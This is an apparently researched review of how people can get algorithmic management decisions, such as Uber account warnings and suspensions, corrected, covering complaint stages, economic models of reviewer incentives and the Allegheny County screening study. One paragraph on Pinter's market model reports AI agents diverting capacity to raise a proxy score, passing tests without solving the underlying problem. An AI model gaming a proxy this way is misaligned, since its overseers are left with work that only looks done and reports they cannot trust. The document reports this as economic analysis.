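# Human correction of algorithmic management decisions: when a complaint can change the outcome

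## Algorithmic management and the three outcomes of a complaint

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work: assigning tasks, drawing up schedules, setting pay, rating people, and disciplining or dismissing them. Lee and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 study of how ride-hailing platforms manage their drivers. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021), a review for the European Commission, groups the practices into direction, evaluation and discipline. In Amazon's warehouses, a handheld scanner shows the item to fetch, the route to it and the time allowed, usually about a minute. Platforms rate drivers and couriers partly on customers' scores. At one warehouse, workers received a text message on the morning of a shift confirming or cancelling it, based on the previous day's productivity figures.

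Scheduling was the most common use of algorithmic management in a representative survey in Spain and Germany, according to *Algorithmic Management: From Technology to Politics and Theory*, a later review of the field. Even a schedule can cost someone a week's wages, and a labour platform can go as far as deactivation, which is the suspension or closure of the account through which a person gets work. The affected party is the person whose work, pay or access changes. That person can usually complain about a wrong decision, but it is much less certain that someone with the power to change the decision will do so.

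### From advice to automatic decision

Wood adapted a scale from the car industry, where engineers grade self-driving vehicles by how much the human driver still has to do. The lowest level is algorithmic assistance, in which software produces a recommendation and a manager decides each time whether to follow it. Under partial automation, a function such as scheduling runs by itself unless a manager steps in. Conditional automation covers direction, evaluation and discipline together, and managers act when the system prompts them. High automation doesn't need managers to act, though they can still overrule a result. Under full automation, managers could not intervene at all, and Wood regards this as an ideal type that remains a long way off. He placed Amazon's logistics closest to conditional automation, and Uber and Deliveroo closer to high automation.

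In its slides for officials in Minnesota, *Driver access to the platform* (2023), Uber says that algorithms spot suspicious activity and that human reviewers take part in the "vast majority" of decisions about account access. In August 2026, however, the Dutch data protection regulator fined the company €825 million over its account suspensions, according to the OECD's *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026).

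One problem is that a human reviewer, the person who re-examines a contested decision, may do very little. Wood cites guidance from British and European data protection authorities under which a reviewer counts only if he has the "authority and competence" to override the software, meaning to depart from its recommendation. At every level of Wood's scale short of full automation, then, somebody could in principle override the software, but the affected party's difficulty is getting the complaint to that person.

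### Communication, evidence uptake, authorised correction

A complaint can have three outcomes. Communication means the organisation receives the complaint and answers it, through a person or a machine. Evidence uptake means a reviewer examines the facts the complainant supplies, and those facts can change the organisation's view of the case. Authorised correction means someone with the power to do so reverses, amends or compensates for the decision, and the organisation carries out the change.

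A complaint can produce some of these outcomes without the others. A support agent who replies within the hour but cannot open the file provides only communication. In another case, a reviewer might watch a driver's dashcam footage, agree with him and recommend restoring his account, but the department that controls accounts ignores the recommendation. The driver has then had evidence uptake but still cannot work.

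The recommendation in the second driver's case was not binding. A correction is binding when the organisation must carry it out. A statute, a court order or a collective agreement can create that duty, as can the firm's own rules, although the firm can rewrite those. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens for a similar test of accountability, which requires that someone can observe the conduct (information), demand a justification for it (debate) and impose consequences (judgment). A complaints panel that can question managers but cannot impose consequences on them does not meet the judgment condition.

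### Alexandru and the fraud warnings

Alexandru, a London driver, started working for Uber in 2018, according to *Alexandru's story*, an interview published by the campaigning charity Privacy International. In 2021 Uber notified him that it had detected fraudulent activity on his account. He saw on social media that many other drivers had received similar alerts, so he assumed it was a fault in the app and ignored it. He had completed 6,000 trips and had a rating of 4.99 out of 5 when a second warning arrived. Knowing that a third would mean suspension, he rang Uber.

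Alexandru's call got him communication, since a person answered and talked to him, but he felt that the agent was reading from a script. The agent kept asking what he had done wrong, maintained that the system detects fraud automatically, and listed the kinds of behaviour that usually raise suspicion, none of which he had done. Marketplace's *Gig workers pay a human price for being managed by algorithms* adds that the support workers did not appear to understand why the software had flagged him.

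The call led to no evidence uptake, since nothing he said about his record could affect the warning. He was even further from authorised correction, because support staff told him that they could not escalate his case to the specialist team unless Uber had suspended him.

Uber never suspended him, but the warnings affected him. One of his last passengers was an elderly woman whose daughter had booked the ride with the wrong postcode. The passenger begged him to drive her to her real address, and he was afraid that leaving the route would cause him to lose his account. Soon afterwards he stopped driving for Uber and went to his union.

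The account of what happened next comes mainly from James Farrar, the founder of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. Farrar told Marketplace that Alexandru used his rights under European data protection law to ask for his data and an explanation of the algorithm, and that Uber eventually called the flag a glitch. About three months after Alexandru first contacted the company, it apologised and said it had sent the warnings in error.

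Someone at Uber had probably examined some evidence by this stage, because the company had concluded that the warnings were wrong. Neither Privacy International nor Marketplace reports whether Alexandru's own facts persuaded them or whether engineers had found a fault affecting many accounts. The apology was a partial correction at best. It withdrew the accusation, but there was no suspension to lift, neither source mentions compensation, and Alexandru had already left.

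The public knows this story from the driver and from organisations that campaign against the platforms. Privacy International's *Managed by Bots* describes how Worker Info Exchange (2021) featured him in a report on the gig economy, for which it had filed more than 500 data requests with seven companies. The apology is the most certain fact in the case, since Uber had no reason to invent an error of its own. Uber also told Privacy International that specialist teams of human reviewers always make the final decisions about drivers' accounts, and that drivers can write to its data protection officer. That may well be true, but it would not have helped Alexandru on the phone, because he had no way to reach the specialists.

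### From wrongful decision to correction, in numbers

For a wrongful decision to be corrected, the affected party has to complain, get a reply, have the evidence examined, reach someone with authority, and see the change carried out. Cases drop out at every step. The following figures are invented and start from 100 wrongful decisions.

| Step | Cases remaining | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
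| Wrongful decisions | 100 | |
| The worker contests the decision | 60 | 60% |
| The organisation answers | 54 | 90% |
| A reviewer examines the evidence | 24 | 44% |
| Someone with authority reverses the decision, and staff carry it out | 12 | 50% |

The organisation answers 54 of 60 complaints, a response rate of 90%, but corrects only 12 of 100 wrongful decisions, a correction rate of 12%. Both figures describe the same complaints desk, though its annual report would probably include only the response rate.

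The overturn rate, which lies between them, is the share of appealed decisions that the organisation reverses, here 12 out of 60, or 20%. It leaves out the 40 people who never complained. It also falls when more workers appeal justified decisions and lose. If another 60 did so, the rate would drop to 10%, although no wronged worker would have fared any worse. Overturn rates from real appeal records can be distorted in both ways.

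The example also suggests which improvements would matter. If the organisation answered every complaint but the shares at later stages stayed the same, corrections would rise only from 12 to about 13. If a reviewer instead examined the evidence in all 54 answered cases and still found for half of the workers, there would be 27 corrections, assuming that the unexamined complaints are as strong as the examined ones, which they may not be. Answering more complaints therefore does little when most of them fail at a later stage. Some also fail for reasons other than missing evidence, because a reviewer can recognise an error and still have reasons to let the decision stand.

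### Enough to open a case, enough to win it

The strength of evidence a complainant needs depends on what he is asking for. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate two standards. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which warrants a review, and the overturn standard if it is sufficient to reverse the original decision. They base their account of contestability on the less stringent triggering standard because they define contesting a decision broadly, to include demanding a review, correction or reconsideration as well as an outright reversal.

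They also distinguish contestability from recourse. Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision next time, and it assumes the present decision was sound. The Uber agent's list of suspicious behaviours was a kind of recourse that would have helped a driver who had done something on the list.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) define what makes a decision wrong in order to work out what should suffice to reverse it. Their definitions apply to fraud detection as follows. Let *y* be 1 if a driver committed fraud and 0 if he did not. The company cannot observe *y*. It uses a model, *p̂*, to estimate the probability of fraud from its stored data about the driver, *x̃*, and issues a warning when *p̂(x̃)* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The warning is normatively incorrect if the driver is innocent (*y* = 0). It is epistemically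 incorrect if the true probability of fraud, given accurate data about him, does not exceed *τ*.

One kind of error can occur without the other. For example, if a company warned drivers whose probability of fraud was at least 0.95, and a group of drivers had a true probability of 0.96, the company would follow its own rule by warning all of them, even though one in 25 would be innocent. Showing that the system worked as designed would not answer an innocent driver's complaint.

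Freiesleben and colleagues then name three kinds of evidence that warrant reversal by the decision maker's own standards:

- Incorrect feature values: the company's data about the person are wrong, and the right data would have led to a different decision. A GPS error that puts a driver miles from his passenger could be an instance.
- Neglected overruling evidence: a fact outside the model's inputs settles the matter, such as a passenger's confirmation that a disputed trip took place.
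- Predictive multiplicity: other models with equally good support give conflicting predictions about the same person.

An explanation of the model's output does not belong on the list. A worker might learn that the system would not have flagged him if he had cancelled fewer trips, and he might find that absurd. On their argument, he has shown at most that the model is wrong in some cases similar to his, and his own warning could still be right.

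Alexandru's record falls between the two standards. His thousands of trips, his near-perfect rating and the wave of similar alerts to other drivers surely show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review under Huang and Grote's standard. They do not prove that any particular trip was honest, and the data that could prove it belonged to Uber. Under Uber's procedure, as support staff described it to him, a driver could reach the specialist team only after being suspended, however strong his evidence.

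### Authority and the means to act

Even conclusive evidence can change a decision only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how governments and public bodies keep control over the AI they adopt, Tran (2026) defines "authoritative corrigibility" as an institution's ability to connect a substantiated challenge to a decision that can change practice. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that is itself open to review, and the practical power to implement that response. An institution can keep its original decision and still meet the test if it documents its reasons and can revise the decision later.

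Tran illustrates how this can fail with two hypothetical hospitals that have each bought a system. Implementation fails at the first hospital, where an oversight committee can order the system's suspension but the hospital cannot switch it off because it has no safe fallback. At the second, moving to a different system would be technically easy, but authorisation fails because no responsible body has to consider a challenge.

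Labour platforms can fail in the same ways. Alexandru's phone call was a failure of authorisation, because the people he could reach had no power over the warning and could not pass him on to those who did. In a failure of implementation, a reviewer clears a driver, but an automatic check locks him out again the next morning or his back pay never arrives. The two failures need different remedies, since giving reviewers more power would not help a driver whose reinstatement the software keeps undoing.

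In AI safety, "corrigibility" is a technical term, introduced by Soares and colleagues, for an AI agent's cooperation with people's corrective interventions. Rost applies the idea to governance, where it concerns external mechanisms with enough authority to correct, constrain or halt a system. Here, corrigibility means how reliably a well-founded challenge changes an organisation's decision or practice. Responsiveness means how reliably an organisation answers complaints, whatever it then does. The invented complaints desk above is highly responsive but not very corrigible.

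### One driver or every driver

Corrections also vary in reach. Restoring one driver's account helps only that driver, while a system-level correction changes the rule, model or data that caused the error so that it doesn't produce more errors.

People can get relief case by case without anyone noticing the pattern. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen in a municipality that uses decision software. Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the file, and according to the documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. As a result, nobody may ever add the complaints together, developers may never receive the relevant change request, and the fault may stay in the model. The paper reconstructs this possible sequence from documents and interviews and does not claim to have observed all of it.

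Workers seem to feel this gap too. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI in different workplace roles, found that those under AI management needed to contest patterns in its decisions, not just single outputs. A complaints form usually has room for only one unfair assignment, which is hard to prove and easy to explain away. Forty such assignments together may show what the system is doing.

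Uber's Minnesota slides list regular reviews of policies and practices and mention feedback from support tickets, so the company at least describes a way for complaints to change its rules. It is unknown whether Alexandru's complaint was used this way. Many drivers had reported alerts like his, and if a single glitch caused them all, the apology to him did nothing for the others. Conversely, engineers can fix a fault and protect every driver from the next false warning, but drivers who lost work because of the last one may still receive nothing.

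## Economic theory: why an organisation may answer without correcting

An organisation can know that a complaint is probably right and still let the decision stand, even if nobody inside it is careless or acting in bad faith. Economists studied versions of this problem long before algorithmic management existed. Their models are mostly about division managers, officials and judges, so they need some adapting to fit a labour platform, and some of the arguments don't apply there.

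### The right to reverse and the power to reverse

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior can always overrule him. Each can put effort into learning what the possible projects are worth. The superior learns everything with probability *E* and otherwise nothing, and each increase in *E* takes more effort than the last. The subordinate learns everything with probability *e* and then proposes the project that suits him best, which on average gives the superior a fraction *α* of *V*, the most she could have gained from any project.

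A superior who is informed about the options picks the one she prefers. If she is uninformed, she approves her subordinate's proposal, because it benefits her on average and a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority over the decision, although the superior keeps formal authority.

The superior investigates up to the point where the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − *αe*)*V*. If the subordinate is nearly always informed and wants nearly what she wants, *αe* is close to 1 and she has little to gain from investigating. If her marginal cost rises in proportion to her effort, a rise in *αe* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts her chance of learning the facts by four-fifths, and doubling the number of subordinates she oversees halves her chance of learning the facts about each. Aghion and Tirole also show that she investigates less when a decision is urgent.

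A reviewer who checks the decisions of fraud-detection software is in the superior's position, and the software is in the subordinate's. If the software is usually right and the queue is long, the reviewer will approve most of its decisions. Uber's statement that human specialists always make the final decision about an account could therefore be accurate even if the software has real authority over most accounts.

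In a variant of the model, the superior can learn the truth and still do nothing. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and undoing his action later costs *c*. The superior overrules him only if the better option is worth more than *c* to her. For a platform, *c* might include staff time, back pay and the awkwardness of admitting a fault. If a driver is worth less than *c* to the firm, it does not reinstate him even when it knows he did nothing wrong.

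Part of Aghion and Tirole's argument supports rubber-stamping. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him stops trying to find things out, so an organisation may benefit from overloading its managers, which makes a promise not to interfere credible. This reasoning applies much less to software than to the head of a division, because software has no motivation to lose, though reversals might discourage the people who tune the fraud model.

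A firm that rents a commercial language model faces a further difficulty, because the vendor fixes in training how far the model's recommendations can move. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, extends the distinction to such models and measures the shift a customer needs to bring one from its usual recommendation to even odds. The figure is 0.51 if the model favours one option 90% of the time, and 2.76 if it does so 99.9% of the time. In tests on an open model before and after the vendor's value training, the training made recommendations considerably harder to reverse. The scenarios were management dilemmas, not complaints. Still, a reviewer who asks such a model for a second opinion may get the same answer however he phrases the question, and his employer has no access to the training that would change it.

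### Paying for closed cases

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider jobs made up of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. Tying pay to the measured tasks gets more of them done, partly because workers put less effort into the rest. Unlike simpler theories, this helps to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff who respond strongly to incentives.

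At a complaints desk, anyone can count closed cases, but it is hard to tell how carefully someone read the evidence. A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Say each case takes five minutes of unavoidable handling, plus *t* minutes of reading. The chance that the reviewer finds a decisive fact is *t*/(*t* + 10), so ten minutes gives him an even chance. Finding one is worth £4 to him, as a bonus or simply as satisfaction. He also earns *w* pounds per closed case, there are always more cases waiting, and he chooses *t* to get the most out of each hour:

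(*w* + 4*t*/(*t* + 10)) / (*t* + 5)

| Pay per closed case | Minutes spent reading | Chance of finding the decisive fact |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 7.1 | 41% |
| £1 | 2.9 | 22% |
| £2 | 0 | 0% |

The reviewer keeps reading as long as another minute on this case brings him more than a minute on the next one would. Pay per case makes the next case more attractive, so he stops sooner, and at £2 per case he doesn't open the file at all. The exact stopping point depends on the invented numbers, but pay per case shortens reading whenever additional reading has diminishing returns. Because the organisation answers more complaints per hour, its responsiveness improves.

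Flat pay removes the reviewer's incentive to move on to the next case, but gives him no reason to read the current one. If finding the fact were worth nothing to him, he wouldn't read under either pay scheme. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice for workers who can hand a task to an AI system and then decide how carefully to check the result. The worker weighs what he gains from success and loses from failure against the effort of checking. In the paper's illustrative example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also places only 0.3 times as much weight on his effort as he does. He therefore checks less than his employer would want. Neither calculation includes the losses of a driver whose account depends on the check, unless the institution chooses to count them as its own.

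They also find that behaviour can change abruptly at a threshold. Of two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors, one may do the task himself while the other delegates it. A platform that tracked average review times might miss such a change.

### The reviewer's threshold

Suppose the reviewer has read everything and thinks the driver is innocent with probability *π*. If he restores the account and is right, he gains *b*. If he restores it and is wrong, he loses *K*. Leaving the account closed brings him nothing either way. He restores it only if

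*πb* − (1 − *π*)*K* > 0, which rearranges to *π* > *K*/(*K* + *b*).

With *K* = 9 and *b* = 1, the threshold is 0.90. A driver who is 80% likely to be innocent stays excluded, because restoring him has an expected value to the reviewer of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. If the driver's own loss from a wrongful exclusion is also 9 and replaces *b*, the threshold falls to 0.50. Restoring him on the same evidence then has an expected value of 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4, so he gets his account back.

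*K* would be much larger than *b* because a restored driver who goes on to defraud the company leaves a record with the reviewer's name on it, whereas a driver wrongly kept out usually disappears from the company's view. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes a related idea that the economist Clare Leaver calls "minimal squawk", in which officials with careers to protect may distort their decisions to avoid public criticism.

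The threshold can keep a driver suspended on evidence that would not have justified suspending him. If the company suspends drivers only when the probability of fraud is above 50%, it might suspend a driver at 70%, who then produces evidence that lowers the figure to 20%. He stays suspended because he is only 80% likely to be innocent and the reviewer requires more than 90%. The same happens to any suspended driver whose probability of fraud ends up between 10% and 50%. Nobody at the company needs to have chosen this rule, which follows from penalising the reviewer for one kind of mistake and not for the other.

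Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, works out when someone who sees an algorithm's prediction should pass the decision to a better-informed person who uses a different probability cutoff. Passing it on is strictly better only if that person's information could move the probability from below both cutoffs to above both, crossing what Xu calls the disagreement interval.

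Suppose a company wants to restore any driver who is more likely innocent than not, but its reviewer restores only those who are at least 90% likely to be innocent. The data put one driver's probability of innocence at 70%, and reading his file will move the reviewer's estimate to either 60% or 85%. An automatic rule with the company's cutoff would restore him. The reviewer will refuse whatever the file shows, so human review leaves him worse off. Xu proves more generally that requiring a human in the loop can worsen decisions for some people, even compared with having no human at all. The result assumes that everyone updates their beliefs correctly and that the company knows its reviewer's cutoff. Experiments are needed to show how people actually behave when they can override an algorithm.

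A reviewer with undistorted incentives may still set a high threshold for reinstatement. Suppose the accusation is assault, and wrongly reinstating the driver would mean a loss of 99 for passengers, while wrongly excluding him would mean a loss of 9 for him. A reviewer who fully counts the driver's loss must then be about 92% sure (99/108) that the accusation is false before reinstating him. At 80%, the driver stays out, and probably should. The company could still pay him while it investigates without putting passengers at risk, so the threshold for compensation can be much lower than the threshold for access to the app.

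### When automated errors become rare

Better software should mean fewer wrongful decisions, but it also makes the remaining ones harder to find, as Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They model tasks, such as labelling data, in which a person checks an AI system's answer. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The person chooses an effort *e*, which places a burden of *c*(*e*) on him, and catches an error, if there is one, with probability *q*(*e*). The employer can't see the effort, only whether the final answer was correct.

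With a payment *R* for each correct answer, a little more effort raises the checker's expected pay by *Rpq*′(*e*). The *p* is there because effort changes the outcome only when the AI has made a mistake. He works until this equals his marginal cost, so

*R* = *c*′(*e*) / (*p* × *q*′(*e*)).

In the simplest case, with *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, getting the reviewer to catch half of all errors takes a payment of 0.5/*p* per correct answer. That is 5 when the AI errs one time in ten, 50 at one in a hundred, and 500 at one in a thousand. Most of this money pays for answers that were already right. Yin and colleagues call this result incentive collapse and credit Bastani and Cachon (2025) with an earlier version.

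A more sophisticated bonus scheme doesn't solve the problem if it still rewards only accuracy. Under any such scheme, the necessary pay provably grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, though it may grow only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. The proof covers bonuses for overall accuracy, payment for agreeing with other checkers, and ordinary random spot checks. Spot checks fail because the AI got almost all the cases right, so a checker who did nothing almost always passes.

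Their solution is to plant "sentinel tasks", cases in which the AI's answer is wrong and the employer knows the right one. Each case is a sentinel with probability *ρ*, and the checker gets a bonus *s* for every sentinel he answers correctly. If he values money in proportion to its amount, then in the simple case above he chooses *e* = *ρs*, which no longer depends on *p*. With one planted case in twenty and a bonus of 10, he again catches half of the errors. The expected bonus is 0.25 per case whether the AI errs one time in ten or one time in a million.

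A platform could do this with its appeals by slipping old suspensions that it later found to be wrongful into the queue and paying reviewers for spotting them. The planted cases would have to look like all the others, which Yin and colleagues recognise as a practical difficulty. A yes-or-no decision adds a second difficulty that labelling mostly avoids, because a reviewer who restored everybody would pass every test. The platform would also have to plant well-founded suspensions and take the bonus away from a reviewer who restored one.

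Sentinels give the reviewer a reason to look, but they don't change his threshold for live cases, which is also harder to reach when errors are rare. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 drivers and only 10 of them are innocent. Six of the innocent drivers complain, and so do 54 of the guilty ones. A complaint therefore raises the probability that a driver is innocent from 1% to 10%. To raise it to 90%, he needs evidence that is 81 times as likely to exist if he is innocent as if he is guilty. If 100 of the 1,000 had been innocent and people complained at the same rates, the evidence would have needed to be only about seven times as likely. An innocent driver is therefore worse off when the system is more accurate, because he needs stronger evidence, although fewer innocent drivers are suspended.

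### Evidence from outside the model

More of the data that produced the accusation probably won't be strong enough evidence to change the outcome. A passenger's confirmation that a disputed trip took place might be, but the software may have no input for it.

Freiesleben and colleagues rank the grounds for contesting a decision by how strongly they support reversing it. Explanations of the model's output rank lowest. Wrong data and conflicting models rank higher because they are signs that the decision didn't follow from what the firm should have known about the person. Evidence that the firm was mistaken about the fact it cares about, which here is whether this driver committed fraud, ranks highest.

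Their definitions explain that order. The company's principle is to remove drivers who commit fraud, and it uses patterns in their data only because it can't observe fraud directly. If the stored data put the probability of fraud at 96% and the passenger's confirmation lowers it to 2%, both figures can be correct for the information behind them. But the second takes into account the same data plus the confirmation, so a company that acts on the first departs from its own principle. The model may well be accurate for drivers with that data, but this driver has shown how he differs from most of them.

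This argument is attractive because a driver doesn't have to persuade the company to adopt new values, but it binds only a company that sincerely holds the values it states. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation between the individual and the decision maker, not in court. In their account, reversal depends on the decision maker staying committed to its principles.

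Evidence also has to be checkable. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other side can verify it at no cost, and soft if it can only be taken as a suggestion. A driver's word is soft, while a message from the passenger's own account is fairly hard, but the platform controls that channel and would have to ask the passenger. The overruling argument is strongest for hard evidence. For soft evidence, the reviewer must again estimate a probability and compare it with his threshold. He has good reason to be suspicious, because complainants choose evidence that helps them and a guilty driver may submit something false.

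### False claims and the case against easy reversal

A guilty driver wants his account back as much as an innocent one does. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, bases a theory of bad service on this point. In his model, an official decides whether a client should get a benefit, and her judgment is correct with probability *q*. The client knows the truth but wants the benefit regardless. A superior can investigate, at a cost, and penalises the official if she was wrong. Only clients she wrongly refused complain. Those who wrongly get the benefit keep quiet, and those she rightly refused don't complain because investigations in the model never err and complaining takes a little effort.

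It would seem obvious that the superior should investigate every complaint. The trouble is what the official then does. Suppose she believes a client doesn't qualify. If she refuses him, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, and then faces investigation with probability *r*₁, the rate for complaints. If she gives in, she is wrong with probability *q*, but no one complains, and she faces investigation only at the rate *r*₂ for approvals. She gives her honest judgment only if

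(1 − *q*)*r*₁ ≤ *q* × *r*₂.

If *r*₁ is high and *r*₂ is low, the official is safer giving people what they want. The superior can prevent this by ignoring some complaints, by investigating more of the approvals nobody has questioned, or both. Prendergast shows that a superior who wants the official to make an effort does both. When investigation costs rise with the square of the investigation rate, his equations give the following rates.

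| Accuracy of the official | Valid complaints investigated | Approvals investigated | Approvals investigated if honesty were no problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 53% | 40% |
| 80% | 95% | 24% | 20% |
| 90% | 99% | 11% | 10% |

When the official is the least accurate, the superior deliberately ignores about a fifth of the complaints, even though she knows that all of them are justified. The model also predicts slow decisions and a general bias against clients. Prendergast's evidence comes from Los Angeles, where in 1998 the police department began to investigate all complaints seriously and to punish officers it found at fault. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half. He takes this as a sign that officers were avoiding confrontations that might lead to a complaint, though other changes in the city over those years may have contributed to the drop.

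This is the best theoretical defence I of an organisation that answers without correcting, and it covers less than it might seem to.

The table shows that the justification weakens as officials get better, so a platform that claims its decisions are highly accurate can't also use this model to explain why it leaves half its complaints unexamined. Prendergast adds that the model fits badly where someone on the other side can complain too. A passenger can object if the company restores a dangerous driver, so the model suits suspected fraud against the platform better than passenger safety. In Prendergast (2002), *Consumers and Agency Problems*, the usefulness of feedback depends on the same divergence of interests. More feedback always improves decisions when clients and the institution want the same outcome, but it can make things worse when they don't.

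False claims can lower accuracy even if reviewers are honest. Suppose 40 innocent and 60 guilty drivers appeal. A lenient reviewer who restores 90% of the innocent and 30% of the guilty makes 4 + 18 = 22 mistakes. A strict reviewer who restores 50% and 5% makes 20 + 3 = 23. If another 60 guilty drivers then appeal because they hear that appeals are easy to win, the lenient reviewer makes 40 mistakes and the strict one 26. These totals count every mistake equally. If keeping out an innocent driver does three times the harm of restoring a guilty one, the lenient reviewer does less harm overall (12 + 36 = 48, against 60 + 6 = 66).

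Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, is more optimistic about appeals. People who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong, and an appeals process uses that knowledge cheaply because the higher tribunal sits only when somebody appeals. This works only if wronged people appeal more readily than the rest, and the cost of appealing can help by discouraging those who were not wronged. Suppose an account is worth £2,000 to any driver, and an appeal succeeds 60% of the time for the innocent and 10% for the guilty. An innocent driver will spend up to £1,200 on an appeal and a guilty one up to £200, so any cost between those amounts deters only the guilty. In practice, a driver who has just lost his income may not have £300 to spend. A deposit refunded if he wins would deter the guilty at a lower expected cost to the innocent, but he would still have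 to find the money first.

The sorting can also break down. If only innocent drivers appealed, a reviewer would infer innocence from the appeal alone and reinstate the driver. Guilty drivers would notice and start appealing too. Edward Schwartz questioned Shavell's result that only legitimate appeals are brought, in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. Shavell (1996) explains in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* that the dispute depends on his assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. He didn't think the criticism damaged his argument. A platform could adopt a version of his assumption by having reviewers judge the evidence, including new evidence, and give no weight to the fact that a driver complained.

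Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody contests. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that adjudicators who expect an appeal against a bad decision will avoid making one, and he extends this to many private procedures. If they anticipate appeals accurately, few take place, so the benefit comes at little expense. But software doesn't respond to the threat of an appeal, and the managers who set its threshold have reason to respond only if reversals count against them. Otherwise, a platform can reinstate drivers one at a time for years without changing the rule that suspends them.

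### Leaving, complaining and competition

Market pressure may correct problems that complaints don't. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation that has got worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and protest (voice). When people leave, the organisation loses money but doesn't learn what went wrong. Voice gives it more information but takes more effort, and tends to weaken when the people who would have complained loudest leave.

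Deactivation doesn't fit this scheme well. A driver whose account the company has closed can't threaten to leave. Any pressure has to come from drivers who still have accounts and fear losing them, and they can't easily tell a wrongful suspension from a deserved one. Alexandru, by contrast, left by choice, and the company lost whatever he knew about the false warnings.

Competition affects the reviewer's threshold mainly through *b*. When there is a queue of applicants, losing a driver costs the company almost nothing. If drivers become scarce and the cost of replacing one rises from 1 to 4, and the company passes this cost on to its reviewers, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 9/13, about 0.69. The reviewer then reinstates a driver who is 80% likely to be innocent, even though neither the law nor anyone's moral views have changed. When the labour market slackens, the reviewer again refuses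 to reinstate such a driver.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a broader version of the question. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents whose objectives combine the firm's profit with a proxy score, which they can raise by, for example, passing a test without solving the problem behind it. When agents divert more capacity to the score, they do less of the useful work that complements human labour, so demand for labour and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which restrains further diversion. But greater total diversion also raises the risk of a common loss, which would cut profits without affecting the proxy score. As that risk grows, useful work contributes less to the agents' objectives, which encourages more diversion. The economy may then settle at either low or high diversion.

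A complaints system judged on closed cases has a proxy score of this kind. Pinter's model suggests that the market would restrain a firm from chasing the score when doing so loses the firm profitable work. This happens when the firm wrongly excludes a driver who is hard to replace, but may not when it has many others. The restraint in the model also operates through lower wages, which does little to help workers. Extra checking does not always help either, because when all firms check more, wages rise and undo part of the effect. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly low diversion, but that is weak evidence about any real economy.

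His model includes neither complaints nor reputation. Reputation could discipline a platform only if workers could see how often it corrects its mistakes and could take their work elsewhere. Usually they can see only how quickly it replies. If drivers chose between platforms on that basis, the invented complaints desk would attract them with its 90% response rate, and its managers would have no commercial reason to correct more than the current 12% of wrongful decisions.

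## Experiments on people who can override an algorithm

To reverse a wrongful decision, a reviewer must first notice that it is wrong. In the economic models, effort uncovers errors at some assumed rate. Experiments and field studies test how well people actually spot a machine's mistakes and whether different pay makes them better at it. These studies have covered child-welfare staff, hiring managers, retail managers and many people recruited online. Their results conflict, and part of the reason seems to be that the studies differed in how much information people had that the software lacked.

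### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a telephone hotline for child abuse and neglect decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that scores every report from 1 to 20. The tool uses administrative records to predict whether a child will be living away from home in the coming months or whether someone will report the family again. When the score for risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

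The county later discovered that the live system had miscalculated some inputs, mainly because database queries returned zeros where the records held other values. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the score shown on the screen and with what the worker did. Their data cover 11,802 reports.

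Workers investigated 66% of reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did better when the tool's score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The social workers who then visited the families seem to have agreed, since in the same 11 to 15 range they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, and for 15% of the others.

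The result is weaker for families with overstated scores, whose position resembles that of a driver falsely accused of fraud. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a comparable pattern only at the very top of the scale, and even there a wrongly labelled family was more likely than not to be investigated. Some of these investigations may have been justified, because a family could miss the threshold for the label by a single point, and because the benchmark was the tool's own prediction with the right inputs rather than what had happened to the child.

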